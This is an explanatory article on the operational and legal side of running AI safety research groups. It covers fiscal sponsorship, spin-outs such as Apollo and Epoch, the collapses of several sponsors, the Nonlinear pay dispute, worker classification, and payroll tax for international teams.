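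Like SparkWell's testimonial, this is weak evidence, and Sevilla gave no period or count. The amount is modest, though. The program had existed for about 16 months when the statement appeared, so 500 hours would be roughly seven hours a week. That is easy to believe for a group of nine full-time staff that was hiring quickly, and the true figure may be higher if Sevilla counted only the hours his existing staff would have had to spend.

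### How Apollo became a company

Apollo had planned to be independent by May 2024. In the last quarter of 2024, its Apollo Research AI Foundation gained nonprofit status in the US. Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities in the first quarter of 2025 because it wanted more autonomy, lower costs and a board suited to its work. But Rethink Priorities still listed Apollo among its sponsored projects for 2025. On January 20, 2026, 32 months after its launch, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC).

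Apollo has not explained the delay. The most likely cause is that it decided to move the project into a company instead of a charity. At the end of 2024 it had a new charity ready to take over the project, but a company needed investors, a different kind of board and a way to acquire work that belonged to a nonprofit.

Apollo said it became a company because AI developers increasingly wanted its tests and research, and it doubted that a nonprofit could grow fast enough to supply them. It also wanted to sell products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. In 2023 it had said that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it had a product that would make AI safer. Two years of difficult fundraising probably made becoming a company more attractive, although Apollo did not mention this in its 2026 announcement.

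A charitable sponsor suited neither plan well. Investors buy shares in the hope of profit, but a charity has no shares to sell and may not distribute profits to owners. Apollo was a program of Rethink Priorities rather than a separate charity, so any money from an investor would have belonged to Rethink Priorities. Selling products would also have been awkward, because a US charity owes income tax on business unrelated to its mission. Rethink Priorities set nothing aside for this tax because it considered all its activities related. Selling commercial software to companies would have made that position harder to defend to the IRS.

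The company also needed the code, research methods and other intellectual property that the team had developed inside a nonprofit with donors' money. US law does not let a charity transfer its assets to private owners for less than they are worth, and the rules are strictest when the people who benefit also have influence over the charity. If Apollo's leaders had moved the code into their new company for free, its shareholders would have received something that donors had paid for. The nonprofit could have lost its tax status, and the people involved could have faced penalties.

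Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the property it wanted to transfer, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. It has not published the price. Research code is rarely sold, so valuing it takes a good deal of judgment, and the firm was working for the buyer. A nonprofit making such a sale should have directors with no stake in the buyer review the valuation, and perhaps get a valuation of its own.

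The company could then start with clear ownership of what it planned to build on. It raised a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) led by the venture fund 50Y. Investors offered more money than it wanted.

The nonprofit's future was still undecided when Apollo made the announcement. Donors had given their money for charitable work, so whatever remained could not become the company's capital. Apollo aimed to spend it in line with the nonprofit's mission, for example on building the field of AI evaluations or on research into scheming. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers research, products and new offices but gives no further news of the nonprofit. Apollo expects philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research. A private foundation that gives the company a grant will have to monitor it closely, as it would a grant to a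 charity still waiting for approval.

Apollo had worried about profit from the start, and in 2023 it said it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, because a company that sells safety tests has an incentive to please its customers. It has tried to limit this incentive by reserving board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. They hold one of the three current seats and will hold two if the board grows to six, so the other directors can outvote them. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was already one of Apollo's official advisers in April 2024. Apollo is working on further safeguards.

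At the end of 2025, a few weeks before the announcement, Apollo advertised its first full-time legal post. The new manager would start in London in the first quarter of 2026 and build legal and compliance functions for the UK, the US and the EU. By then the valuation, the purchase and the investment round would be over, so Apollo presumably relied on outside lawyers for its most complicated transaction. A sponsored group of 15 or 20 people can reasonably do without its own lawyer because the sponsor handles compliance, but Apollo had known since 2023 that it would leave its sponsor, and since late 2024 that it would leave fairly soon. EV's trouble with hurried and uneven outside counsel suggests that a group that expects to leave its sponsor should hire a lawyer before it does.

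Apollo now has to handle the operations work it used to buy. By May 2026 it had three people in a new San Francisco office, planned to open another in Washington in June and was offering to sponsor visas for new staff.

### Moving from one charity to another

Epoch left Rethink Priorities in early 2025 and became an independent 501(c)(3) with its own board. This was legally simpler because a charity may give its assets to another charity that will use them for the same purposes, so no sale was needed.

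Rethink Priorities awarded the money to the new charity, Epoch Artificial Intelligence, as a grant of $3,080,000 in 2024, according to Siviq, which reproduces charities' tax returns. Rethink Priorities paid out only $422,000 of the $3.53 million it awarded to other nonprofits that year, so at the end of 2024 it still owed Epoch at least $2.66 million. It also held the $1.36 million restricted to Epoch's work, which means that shortly before independence at least $4 million meant for Epoch was still in its sponsor's accounts. Epoch spent about $3 million in all of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. There is no sign that Rethink Priorities paid late, but a group in this position should get the payment dates in writing before it takes over its own payroll.

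Epoch also hired someone who knew how the sponsor worked. *Rethink Priorities Special Projects Program*, a listing for prospective applicants, names María de la Lama as an associate on the sponsor's team. She is now Epoch's chief operating officer and a board member, according to Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. Few groups will be able to hire from their sponsor, and some sponsorship agreements may forbid it, but doing so is an excellent way to learn which filings and contracts the sponsor has been handling. Epoch had planned to expand its operations team in 2025. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists an operations associate and a finance operations associate as well as de la Lama.

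An in-house team makes more sense as the budget grows, because a sponsor's percentage fee grows with it. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). At the 14% that Rethink Priorities now quotes to new projects, the fee on that spending would be $700,000. Epoch has advertised an operations associate job at $60,000–70,000, so the fee would pay for a good-sized team and still leave money for an auditor, insurance and outside lawyers. Epoch may well have paid less than 14%, but even at half that rate the saving would be large. For an organization spending $600,000 a year, a sponsor makes more sense, because a 14% fee would barely cover one employee.

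### When to start the separation

Sentient Futures separated from its parent at an earlier stage. It began as AI for Animals, a project inside Hive, a small animal advocacy charity, and became a separate legal entity about a year and a half later. According to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, the separation succeeded but took much more time and effort than Hive had expected, with about nine months between the decision and full independence. The writer, who worked on it from Hive's side, thinks three to five months would often be enough, especially if the new organization already has charitable status.

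Hive at first leaned toward keeping the project for the long term. Experienced operations staff advised against it, because sponsorship becomes a heavy burden for a small charity and leaves people unsure who owns what and who is accountable. Deciding to separate and telling the project's team was the hardest part. Hive and Sentient Futures then followed a shared plan that gave each task an owner and a deadline. Separating nearly all their accounts took a lot of time, particularly for the Sentient Futures team. Supporters and funders kept confusing the two organizations for a while.

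The writer recommends starting the separation as soon as the project's focus clearly differs from the parent's, since every shared system makes separating slower and more expensive. Robinson makes much the same argument about legal debt at EV. The argument applies best to parents like Hive, for which sponsorship is a sideline. Rethink Priorities has a team whose job is to run other people's projects, so its clients have less reason to hurry.

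Apollo might even have been worse off if it had left on schedule. If it had moved into its own foundation in early 2025, it would have set up payroll, insurance and accounts there, then moved its staff again a year later when it became a company. It would have had to buy the intellectual property either way. A group that has not decided what it wants to become is probably better off staying with a competent sponsor until it has.

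A group can prepare for its exit long before it sets a date. Apollo, for example, gave its funders notice from the beginning that it might become a company. A founder should write the exit terms into the first agreement and have someone in charge of operations before the group leaves its sponsor. Foreign staff need particular care because a work visa usually names the employer, so the new organization may have to be able to sponsor them before they can move. Truthful AI, another safety research group, switched to Rethink Priorities from a different sponsor, and its director, Owain Evans, credits the Special Projects team with maintaining his visa.

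A project that wants to leave its sponsor also needs time from the sponsor's staff, and may have to wait if they are busy. Rethink Priorities has been preparing to spin out the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which grew out of its AI governance team and has different operational needs. Rethink Priorities reported that this work and changing US compliance requirements had put extra demands on its operations in 2025.

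## When the sponsor fails or closes

Epoch could take its money when it left Rethink Priorities because the sponsor had not spent it. Some sponsors have spent their projects' money before the projects asked for it. Three American sponsors that did this, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, the San Francisco Parks Alliance and the International Humanities Center, served neighborhood groups, parks and activists rather than AI safety researchers, and published accounts of their collapses do not name a safety project that lost money. This is only weak reassurance, because a small group might not want its funders to read about such a loss. The same legal mechanism would apply to a safety project under comprehensive sponsorship, because its grant also sits in the sponsor's bank account.

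### The Federation of Neighborhood Centers

In the summer of 2025 Lil' Filmmakers, a youth film program in Philadelphia, believed its sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC), was holding $170,000 for it. It had joined FNC nearly ten years earlier for back-office help, much as a research group would. In March FNC failed to pay the rent on the program's studio. It later paid the rent and late fees, and the program's founder, Janine Spruill, assumed the problem was an isolated one. On August 27 Spruill, her four staff and the young people in her summer program did not get paid. FNC's new chief executive had started the day before and had frozen all outgoing payments while he worked out how much money FNC had. In November FNC announced that it would end its sponsorship program on December 31, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*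 (2025).

FNC's bookkeeping did not keep up as its revenue grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023. It did not always collect receipts, it sent projects outdated or wrong balances, and it let projects write checks for money they did not have. FNC would still have looked like a safe choice, because it had been a charity since 1964 and a sponsor since 2012, and it charged most projects around 10%, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Federation of Neighborhood Centers*.

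Those checks cleared because other projects had money with FNC. Social Impact Commons, a nonprofit that supports fiscal sponsors, reviewed the books and concluded that one batch of projects had in effect lent money to another, with no record of whose money had gone to whom. EV also paid for projects that overspent, but with unrestricted money, which it was free to use that way. Social Impact Commons saw no sign of bad intent at FNC. FNC's new chief executive also rules out theft and blames poor management, but his account carries less weight because he was previously president of FNC's board.

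Estimates of the loss differ. Social Impact Commons found that 24 active projects had lost $426,081. A campaign led by Spruill and two other project leaders puts the total at $719,812 across 62 organizations, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, which does not explain how the campaign counted. The campaign's total is most likely higher because it included groups that had closed or left. Of the 104 projects under FNC late in 2025, 39 were closed or defunct and 34 had moved to new sponsors or become independent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations*. If the campaign's total includes the 24 active projects, the other 38 groups lost about $7,700 each on average, which is plausible for small or dormant projects. Some of the difference may also come from the $84,489 that groups under FNC lost through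 Flipcause, an online donation platform that went bankrupt. The review counted that loss separately.

Neither total includes the harm caused by the disruption. Ones Up, a career program for teenagers with a budget of about $800,000, closed permanently. Its leaders had to tell young people at what should have been a summer kickoff that nobody would pay them.

Projects with government money did better than others. FNC managed about $380,000 in awards for four recipients of the city's anti-violence grants, and the city could largely account for the money. City officials helped those groups close their accounts and look for new sponsors but could do little about grants from other donors.

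FNC planned a relief fund for the rest of the loss. The fund would pay projects in proportion to their losses, but the money would have to come from new donations. A coalition of about 30 former FNC groups objected, partly because it wanted help for every project the collapse had harmed, and partly because the relief paperwork included a promise not to disparage FNC. Social Impact Commons warned that donors were waiting for the two sides to agree and would eventually lose interest. FNC's chief executive could not tell WHYY when the relief money would arrive.

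### San Francisco and Los Angeles

The San Francisco Parks Alliance was 53 years old and sponsored roughly 90 neighborhood groups when it closed in June 2025. Its leaders had admitted to spending at least $3.8 million in restricted funds on operating costs, according to KQED. The Parks Alliance used its projects' money to cover its own expenses, whereas FNC had mostly used one project's money to pay for another.

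Crane Cove Park, which belongs to the Port of San Francisco, lost the most money. A family foundation had given $3 million for a playground and other work there, and the Parks Alliance admitted to the foundation that it had spent $1.9 million of the gift on its own operations. The city's parks department learned in June 2024 that the Alliance was short of cash but did not warn the Port. The Port invited bids for the construction work the next month, Mission Local (2025) reports. Smaller groups also lost money. Friends of Franklin Square Park lost $148,406 and could no longer afford snacks for its cleanup volunteers, according to The Potrero View.

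Readers of the Alliance's tax returns could have foreseen trouble, because the returns showed a loss in each of the last five years. A city supervisor said at a hearing that net assets had fallen from almost $30 million in 2019 to about -$500,000 by June 2024. The treasurer said at the same hearing that he had never raised a concern about the returns. It also emerged there that the former chief operating officer had never logged into the financial software.

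A private firm wound up the Alliance outside the courts and asked groups to submit their claims by December 1, 2025. Local donors also raised millions of dollars for a separate relief fund, which became the model for FNC's plan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A group's chance of recovering its money therefore depended partly on how generous local donors were, and Social Impact Commons doubted that donors in Philadelphia could match those in San Francisco. One donor did much better than the projects. After reading about the Alliance's trouble in the press, he got his $27,500 back on request and gave it to the same group through another sponsor. The city attorney and the controller had opened a joint review in May, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney David Chiu and Controller Greg Wagner launch public integrity review* (2025).

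The International Humanities Center (IHC), a Los Angeles sponsor with over 200 projects, had failed in much the same way in the winter of 2011–12. Its director reportedly admitted that it owed at least $1 million and had $10,000. Estimates of the loss range from $890,000, for the 45 or so projects on one list, to about $1.5 million for all the projects, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The true figure may never be known, because the projects mostly relied on IHC's unreliable reports for their balances. One of them, the Afghan Women's Mission, lost $400,000 that would have supported schools and a clinic.

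IHC seems to have had no outside audit before 2008. When auditors examined its accounts, they reclassified as restricted much of the money IHC had been treating as its own, and its unrestricted net assets went from positive to minus $300,000. Some of the loss may have been theft. Several people told Nonprofit Quarterly that an employee had put a six-figure sum of project money into a fraudulent investment scheme, but IHC never reported this to the authorities and nobody has proved it.

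### Why projects rarely get the money back

A restricted fund is usually an entry in the sponsor's books rather than a separate bank account. If a sponsor's fees stop covering its own rent and salaries, its bank balance can still look healthy, because most of the money in it belongs to projects' funds. The sponsor can pay its own bills from that balance, intending to put the money back. New grants then cover the spending of projects whose money the sponsor has already used. This can continue for years if deposits keep pace with withdrawals. Projects notice only when deposits fall behind and the sponsor starts to pay more slowly.

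The law forbids a fiscal sponsor from spending a project's money on other things, but it gives the project little power to stop it. *Doing Right by the Projects*, a 2012 article by Colvin, a lawyer who wrote a standard book on sponsorship, explains that a sponsor holds each project's fund in trust for that project's charitable purposes. If the sponsor breaks that trust, the state attorney general can intervene. However, the attorney general acts for the public, and a project cannot force the office to take its case.

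Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) says a project leader may be able to sue under the sponsorship agreement. Grantmakers in the Arts' *Fiscal Sponsorship Is Maturing as a Field* says a project without a written agreement has no recourse. Suing is also harder under comprehensive sponsorship, because the project is legally part of the organization it would want to sue. Even a strong claim would recover little from a sponsor with no money.

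Whether a gift is restricted to the project depends on what the sponsor or the project promised donors. If nobody promised that the gift would go to the project, a line with the project's name in the sponsor's accounts does not restrict the money. Under grant-based sponsorship, only money the sponsor has not yet passed on is at risk, because money already granted belongs to the project's own entity.

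State enforcement over restricted grants can go as far as a court judgment, as it did against ZeroDivide, a San Francisco charity that ran a journalism program and a technology program with restricted grants from six foundations. As its unrestricted income shrank between 2014 and 2016, ZeroDivide allegedly spent about $606,000 of those grants on other programs and on staff who worked on neither of the two. Its board knew and failed to stop it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Stipulated Judgment Against ZeroDivide for Misspending Donations* (2022). The state also accused the charity of keeping inadequate records and failing to file annual reports.

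The two sides settled in April 2022 through a stipulated judgment, an agreement they asked a court to enter as its order. Under the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment* (2022), ZeroDivide and its directors and officers owed $326,008 to the journalism program's new sponsor, for use only on that program. They were jointly liable, so the state could demand the full amount from any of them. They also owed $138,525 in penalties, late fees and legal costs. The settlement required the directors to dissolve the charity and barred two officers from running a California charity for three years. The defendants denied the allegations, so the settlement does not establish that they broke the law, but it shows that the state expects a charity in financial trouble to cut its costs or close while its restricted money is still there. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment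 Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* (2022) points out that the charity may not borrow that money either.

This is about as well as a project can hope to do, and the recovery was still slow. The settlement came in 2022, six years after ZeroDivide stopped operating, and the payment was a little over half of what ZeroDivide had allegedly misspent across the two programs. A research group with three salaries to pay would have closed long before then.

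It is unclear how often sponsors fail like this. An accounting professor at Ohio State University told The Philadelphia Inquirer that financial trouble is much less frequent at fiscal sponsors because they usually have strong controls. But a California official told a conference in 2022 that many regulators now regularly see sponsors divert project money, according to LexBlog (2022). Neither remark comes with figures, and both could be true, since regulators hear mainly about the failures.

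Better data would help, but Geering notes in *The Legal Value of Fiscal Sponsorship* that neither the federal tax code nor state corporate law defines fiscal sponsorship. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give sponsors new reporting duties. TSNE, which sponsors more than 50 organizations, warns in its *Policy Alert* (2026) that the bill could harm the sector. The bill was still in committee when TSNE wrote.

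### Sponsors that close in good order

A sponsor can also close while it still has all its projects' money. Open Collective Foundation announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve, and it ended its sponsorship program on September 30. Acuay and Westdijk (2024), in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors*, report that the staged closure gave many groups time to set up their own charities or find new sponsors. They mention no missing money but acknowledge that many other groups had to stop operating.

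Seven months is a tight deadline for a project that has to wait for the IRS to approve its own charity, and it is even tighter if the project also has to transfer its foreign staff's visas.

Rethink Charity, which is separate from Rethink Priorities, wound down its sponsorship program in 2022 and helped its projects plan their next steps. It believed other sponsors could offer services at least as good for a similar price, and it listed EV's operations team and Rethink Priorities among the alternatives. EV decided to close the following year, so a project that chose EV would soon have had to move again. A project can move without losing any of its grant, but someone has to spend months setting up new contracts, payroll and bank accounts. In a small group without operations staff, that person is usually the founder.

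### Checking a sponsor

Outsiders could have seen most of these collapses coming a year or more ahead. Colvin suggests looking at the balance sheet in the sponsor's Form 990, the public annual return that US charities file. If unrestricted net assets are negative and total assets are smaller than restricted assets, the sponsor may already have spent project money. IHC's unrestricted net assets went negative in 2008, so its projects could have moved in 2009, more than two years before the collapse.

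Rethink Priorities would have passed a rough version of this test at the end of 2024. It had over $17 million in the bank, enough to pay the rest of Epoch's grant and cover its own $10.4 million in restricted funds, leaving aside any other debts.

A return can appear almost two years after the problem starts, and the test is only as good as the bookkeeping behind it. Before signing, a founder should therefore ask for more than the public filings:

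1. The latest audited accounts and a recent balance sheet. If the sponsor has no outside auditor, she should probably look elsewhere.
2. The sponsor's policy on reserves. It needs enough unrestricted money to pay its own costs if fees suddenly drop.
3. Its rule for projects that run out of money. Colvin thinks a sponsor should refuse to advance them anything, even if they have to lay off staff. This sounds harsh, but FNC's leniency cost its other projects hundreds of thousands of dollars. Grants that reimburse past spending need particular care, because someone has to pay the bills until the funder does.
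4. Who can move project money. Large payments should need a second person's approval.
5. How long payments take, and whether she can see her balance at any time.
6. References from current and former projects, and proof that the sponsor is in good standing with state regulators. San Francisco's Community Challenge Grants Program's *Choosing a Fiscal Sponsor* recommends both.
7. A written agreement that, besides the exit terms, commits the sponsor to hold the money for the project's purposes and account for it separately. Her grant letters should name the same purposes. Nonprofit Brief adds that some funders must consent before unspent money can move.

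After a project signs with a sponsor, the most useful warning sign is a change in how fast the sponsor pays. IHC used to send money to a biological station in Panama on the day it asked. In 2011 payments began to take two or three weeks, and the station's director wondered whether she should send her requests earlier. Records that keep changing are another sign. The director of a Philadelphia cooking program asked FNC for documents to support a grant report and received an incomplete set, then a completely different one ten minutes later. His program left in January 2025, seven months before the freeze, and had to wait until May for its money but got all of it.

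A project should also keep its own record of every grant and payment, and compare it with the sponsor's statement each month. Colvin warns particularly about a positive balance that depends on money the sponsor's general fund owes the project. The project's cash should always exceed its unpaid bills. This work takes perhaps an hour or two a month, but someone at the project has to do it, even if the sponsor handles everything else.

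The founder can also limit her possible loss. If her foundation pays the $600,000 in quarterly installments, the sponsor will rarely hold much more than $150,000 of it at a time, but she will depend on each later installment arriving.

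## Pay, tax and written terms: the Nonlinear dispute and international teams

A group whose money is safe can still get into trouble over how it pays people. The best-known case in the field involves Nonlinear, a small organization that supported AI safety projects. In 2022 two people worked for it in person while living and traveling with its three core staff. In September 2023 a former manager of a shared office for people in the field published a long post about how Nonlinear had paid, housed and treated the two, based largely on interviews with them. Nonlinear replied that December with a rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages.

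Both accounts are partisan. The post's writer warned that he had sought out negative information, and Nonlinear was defending its reputation. The two sides agree on many of the basic facts about pay, though they disagree about much else.

### What each side says they agreed

One of the two had answered an advertisement for an assistant who would also run operations. The other arrived as a guest, began working on Nonlinear's projects a few months later and eventually managed a fund with money Nonlinear had raised.

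| Question | The critical post | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's pay | A verbal agreement on a package worth $70,000–75,000 a year. She got $1,000 a month in cash and the rest as rent, food and travel | $1,000 a month plus all expenses, worth about $70,000 by its estimate. It never planned to make the expenses add up to a set figure |
| What was in writing | The nonprofit never legally employed either worker | It sent the assistant a work contract and recorded her interviews |
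| The assistant's duties | Household chores and daily errands, which she found demeaning | She knew about these tasks before she accepted, and they took about 10% of her time by her own records |
| The project manager's pay | Nothing for five months, about $1,000 a month for two, and about $6,000 after she left | $1,000 a month plus expenses, then pay that she set herself at an annual rate of $72,000 |
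| The project's money | She expected financial independence once her project launched | She managed a fund of about $240,000 that belonged to Nonlinear |

According to the post, one cofounder paid both workers from his own money, and nobody kept accounts to check that the assistant's package reached the promised value. Nonlinear replies that it did all the accounting the law required, as far as it knows, and that accounting was part of the assistant's job. The post also reports that one cofounder had thought of the project manager as an employee since the end of February 2022, while another thought that she was traveling and collaborating with them by choice and that the money was a gift.

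A signed contract would have settled that last point, because it would have named an employer and a start date. The two sides disagree on whether the assistant's payments began in February or April. A contract could also have specified how to value her housing and travel, and what Nonlinear owed her if they came to less than the agreed sum. Nonlinear estimates that about $58,000 of the $70,000 was expenses, so most of her pay depended on a calculation that nobody had agreed to do.

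A one-page expenses policy would have helped too. The workers told the post's writer that they once spent several days driving around Puerto Rico looking for cheap medical care, because they did not know whether Nonlinear would pay for it.

A separate two-paragraph agreement, signed before the worker started, might have prevented the argument over the fund. It could have stated who owned the money, who could spend it and whether the project would ever become independent. Nonlinear says it had described her in writing as the fund's project manager, had never sent her a grant agreement and had told her not to open a separate bank account. She told the post's writer that she quit after learning that the money would stay in Nonlinear's account. A clause specifying her last day of work might also have prevented a smaller argument over pay that, according to Nonlinear, she requested for weeks she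 had worked after quitting.

Other disagreements would have arisen under any contract. Housing and flights may cost an employer $58,000 and be worth much less to someone who would rather choose her own apartment. When the assistant resigned, she asked for her package as a salary, and a cofounder understood her to want the salary on top of her expenses. An assistant may also find laundry and grocery shopping demeaning even if her contract lists them as duties. Nonlinear's assistant later wrote that the contract and the salary were not really the issue. Nonlinear regards this as changing the subject, but by its own account it had sent her a contract and the dispute happened anyway.

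Nonlinear has since stopped living with its employees, made all its jobs remote, ended the pay arrangement and decided to hire assistants only if they have done the job before.

### Employee or contractor

Even a clear contract cannot override employment law. It is hard to tell which country's law applied to Nonlinear's workers because the group kept moving. This is easier to work out for a founder who stays in one place, but calling a worker a "contractor" in the agreement does not determine which law applies.

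For US federal tax, a worker is an employee if the organization has the right to control what she does and how she does it, according to the IRS's *Employee (common-law employee)*. This applies whatever the organization calls her, and even if she works part-time. A researcher who chooses her own experiments can still be an employee, because the organization may have the right to direct her without ever using it. The IRS considers control over the work, control over the money (for instance, who pays for equipment and whether the worker can lose money) and the relationship between the parties.

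The Department of Labor applies a different test for the minimum wage and overtime. According to Big Ideas for Small Business' *Navigating Worker Classification*, the department proposed a rule in 2026 that would give actual practice more weight than what a contract makes possible. California is stricter than either agency. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless, among other things, her work falls outside the hiring organization's usual business. Vida's *IRS 20-Point Checklist for Independent Contractors (2026)*, a software vendor's guide, gives the example of a company that hires programmers to write software, an arrangement that will almost never pass this kind of test. A research organization that hires a researcher is in much the same position, although California exempts some professions.

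Misclassifying an employee as a contractor deprives her of the minimum wage, overtime, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. It also shifts the employer's share of payroll tax onto her.

### Room and board

An employer can usually count some housing toward the minimum wage. The US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, California's is $16.90 in 2026, and the UK's has been £12.71 since April 2026 for people aged 21 and over. Someone who works full time for $1,000 a month in cash earns about $5.77 an hour. US federal law lets the employer add the reasonable cost of room and board if they mainly benefit the employee and the employer keeps records. UK law counts only housing, up to £11.10 a day. US federal law also requires overtime pay for most employees whose salary, not counting room and board, is below $684 a week.

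Housing is also normally taxable pay. It is exempt only if it is on the employer's business premises, for the employer's convenience and a condition of the job, according to *Employer Provided Housing and Housing Stipends*, a guide from the accounting firm Kahn Litwin. An employer who seeks the exemption by arguing that the housing is for her own convenience therefore weakens her case for the minimum wage credit, which depends on the housing mainly benefiting the employee.

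The tax on a pay package that is mostly housing and travel can use up nearly all the cash. Suppose a US employer offers a single person $12,000 in cash and $58,000 in taxable housing, food and personal travel in 2026. On $70,000 of pay she owes $5,355 in social security and Medicare taxes and about $6,570 in federal income tax. The employer has to take both out of the $12,000, which leaves her about $75 for the year before any state tax. Business travel is not taxable, so the tax might be lower if some of the trips were for work, but the employer would need records showing which ones were.

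### Personal liability for payroll tax

An American employer withholds income tax from each paycheck, along with the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. That share is 7.65% of pay, and the employer adds the same amount, according to Anders' *2026 Annual Payroll Taxes and Withholdings Update*. The Social Security part, 6.2%, applies only to the first $184,500 of annual wages in 2026, while the Medicare part has no limit.

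The withheld money belongs to the government, and the employer holds it in trust until paying the IRS. If the employer fails to pay, the IRS can charge the full amount to the people responsible, through the trust fund recovery penalty. They can include officers, employees and members of a nonprofit's board, according to the IRS's *Employment taxes and the Trust Fund Recovery Penalty (TFRP)*. An employee who only pays bills on a superior's instructions is not responsible. Federal law also generally protects unpaid, honorary board members who take no part in the finances and do not know that the employer failed to pay the tax.

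The IRS has to find that the person acted willfully, but she need not have had a bad motive. It is enough that she knew or should have known about the unpaid tax and was plainly indifferent to it. Paying other creditors first is a sign of willfulness. A founder could easily do this when a quarterly grant installment arrives late and she pays the cloud computing bill to keep an experiment running. With three single employees on $120,000 each, she would be withholding roughly $20,000 a quarter in federal tax. If she spends it, the IRS can pursue her savings and house for that sum plus interest. She has 60 days from the IRS's letter to appeal.

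Outsourcing payroll does not remove this risk. The IRS can hold people at the client responsible, as well as people at the payroll company or professional employer organization. A founder should check in her own IRS account that the deposits arrive. She can also choose an IRS-certified professional employer organization, which takes over liability for federal employment tax on the wages it pays.

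### Three researchers in three countries

Suppose the founder's three researchers live in California, London and Bengaluru. She has no legal entity outside the United States, and at first pays all of them by monthly invoice. This seems cheap because she owes nothing beyond the agreed fees. For the Californian, she files a form reporting the year's payments. The reporting threshold has risen from $600 to $2,000 for certain recipients, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *IRS Publication 15 Provides Recap of OBBBA Tax Provisions*. The other two give her a form certifying that they are foreign, and she normally withholds no US tax as long as they do all their work abroad. If one of them works in California for a month, part of the fee may become taxable in the US, apart from any visa question.

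The table compares what each person owes as a contractor with what the employer would add and withhold if she were an employee. It uses 2026 rates and assumes each person is single, with no other income or deductions.

| | California | London | Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed pay | $120,000 | £90,000 | ₹5 million |
| Contractor pays | About $17,000 in self-employment tax, plus income tax | About £26,500 in income tax and National Insurance | Income tax, after registering for India's goods and services tax |
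| Employer adds | $9,180 in payroll tax, plus workers' compensation and any state charges | £12,750 in National Insurance and about £1,300 for a pension | 12% of basic pay to a provident fund, which some employers cap, and a reserve for a long-service payment |
| Employer withholds | $9,180 in payroll tax and about $17,600 in federal income tax, plus state tax | About £27,200 in income tax and National Insurance, plus a pension contribution | Income tax and the employee's own provident fund contribution |
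| Money goes to | The IRS and California's tax agencies | HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) and a pension provider | The Income Tax Department and the provident fund |

The Californian's arrangement is the most likely to cause trouble. If the IRS decides after a year that she was an employee, it will usually charge the organization back taxes at reduced rates. On her pay, these come to $12,816 if the founder reported the payments and $16,452 if not. The organization would have owed $9,180 if it had treated her as an employee from the start. The reduced rates do not apply to an employer who deliberately ignored the rules. California can add a penalty of $5,000 to $15,000 for each willful misclassification, and the researcher may have claims of her own.

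In the UK, HMRC can claim unpaid tax going back six years if an employer was careless and 20 if it acted deliberately. But it has limited power over an American charity with no British presence, and the researcher may have to account for some of the tax himself. UK law also recognizes "workers", a group between employees and the self-employed, who are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Employers must give both workers and employees written terms by their first day. The researcher in Bengaluru has to handle her own tax registration, foreign payments and retirement savings, and she has no sick pay or notice period.

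To fix this, the founder hires the Californian through her own payroll. An employer of record can employ the researchers in London and Bengaluru on her behalf. It already has a local entity and tax registrations, so it can issue a lawful local contract, run payroll and pay pension contributions. It invoices her for the salary, the employer's costs and its fee, typically a few hundred dollars a month per person. At $600 a month each, the fees for two employees would be $14,400 a year, which is probably less than the cost of setting up and maintaining two foreign entities. If she had six people in London, a British entity might be cheaper.

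A founder who hires through an employer of record still directs the research, and to dismiss someone, she has to follow local notice and dismissal rules through that intermediary. In some countries, having a person who makes decisions or signs contracts for the organization can also create a taxable presence, whoever runs the payroll. This is unlikely to matter for a junior researcher but could for a country director.

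FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit with more than 30 staff, employs people in the US directly and people elsewhere through an employer of record. It advertises research scientist jobs at $120,000–190,000, depending on experience and location, and asks remote staff to overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. It also gives candidates a paid trial of one to two weeks. Such a trial needs its own short contract, because the candidate may write code the group wants to keep, and a visa or current employer may forbid other paid work.

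AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, has a team spread over several countries and instead uses a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. In a testimonial on Ashgro's site, the website's coordinator credits the sponsor with working out how to pay the team and track its budget "with minimal hassle". Once a sponsor's staff have worked out how to pay someone in a given country, they can do the same for other projects.

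Difficult cases still take time. Ashgro's advertisement for an operations associate lists past tasks such as invoicing the UK government, finding out why money from a set of grants had stopped arriving, and working out how to withhold tax from prizes. Withholding depends on where the winners live and where they did the work, and the organizers of a research competition may not think to ask about either until they have announced the results.

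### Grants to individuals

Many AI safety researchers live on grants made to them personally, often for six months or a year. In the US, these grants are generally taxable, except for the part of a scholarship that covers a degree student's tuition and required course costs. The funder usually withholds no tax, so the researcher has to estimate it and pay quarterly. If the IRS treats the research as self-employment, the researcher owes about $8,500 in self-employment tax on a $60,000 grant, plus any income tax. It is sometimes unclear whether the research counts as self-employment, particularly for a one-off grant with no required product. Grantees should get advice before setting their budgets, since they can rarely ask the funder for more money to cover tax.

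An independent researcher who joins a sponsor such as Ashgro still pays normal income tax on her salary, but the sponsor withholds it from each paycheck. The employer's share of payroll tax usually comes out of the grant, so $60,000 in funding leaves a salary of perhaps $50,000 after that tax, the sponsor's fee and insurance.

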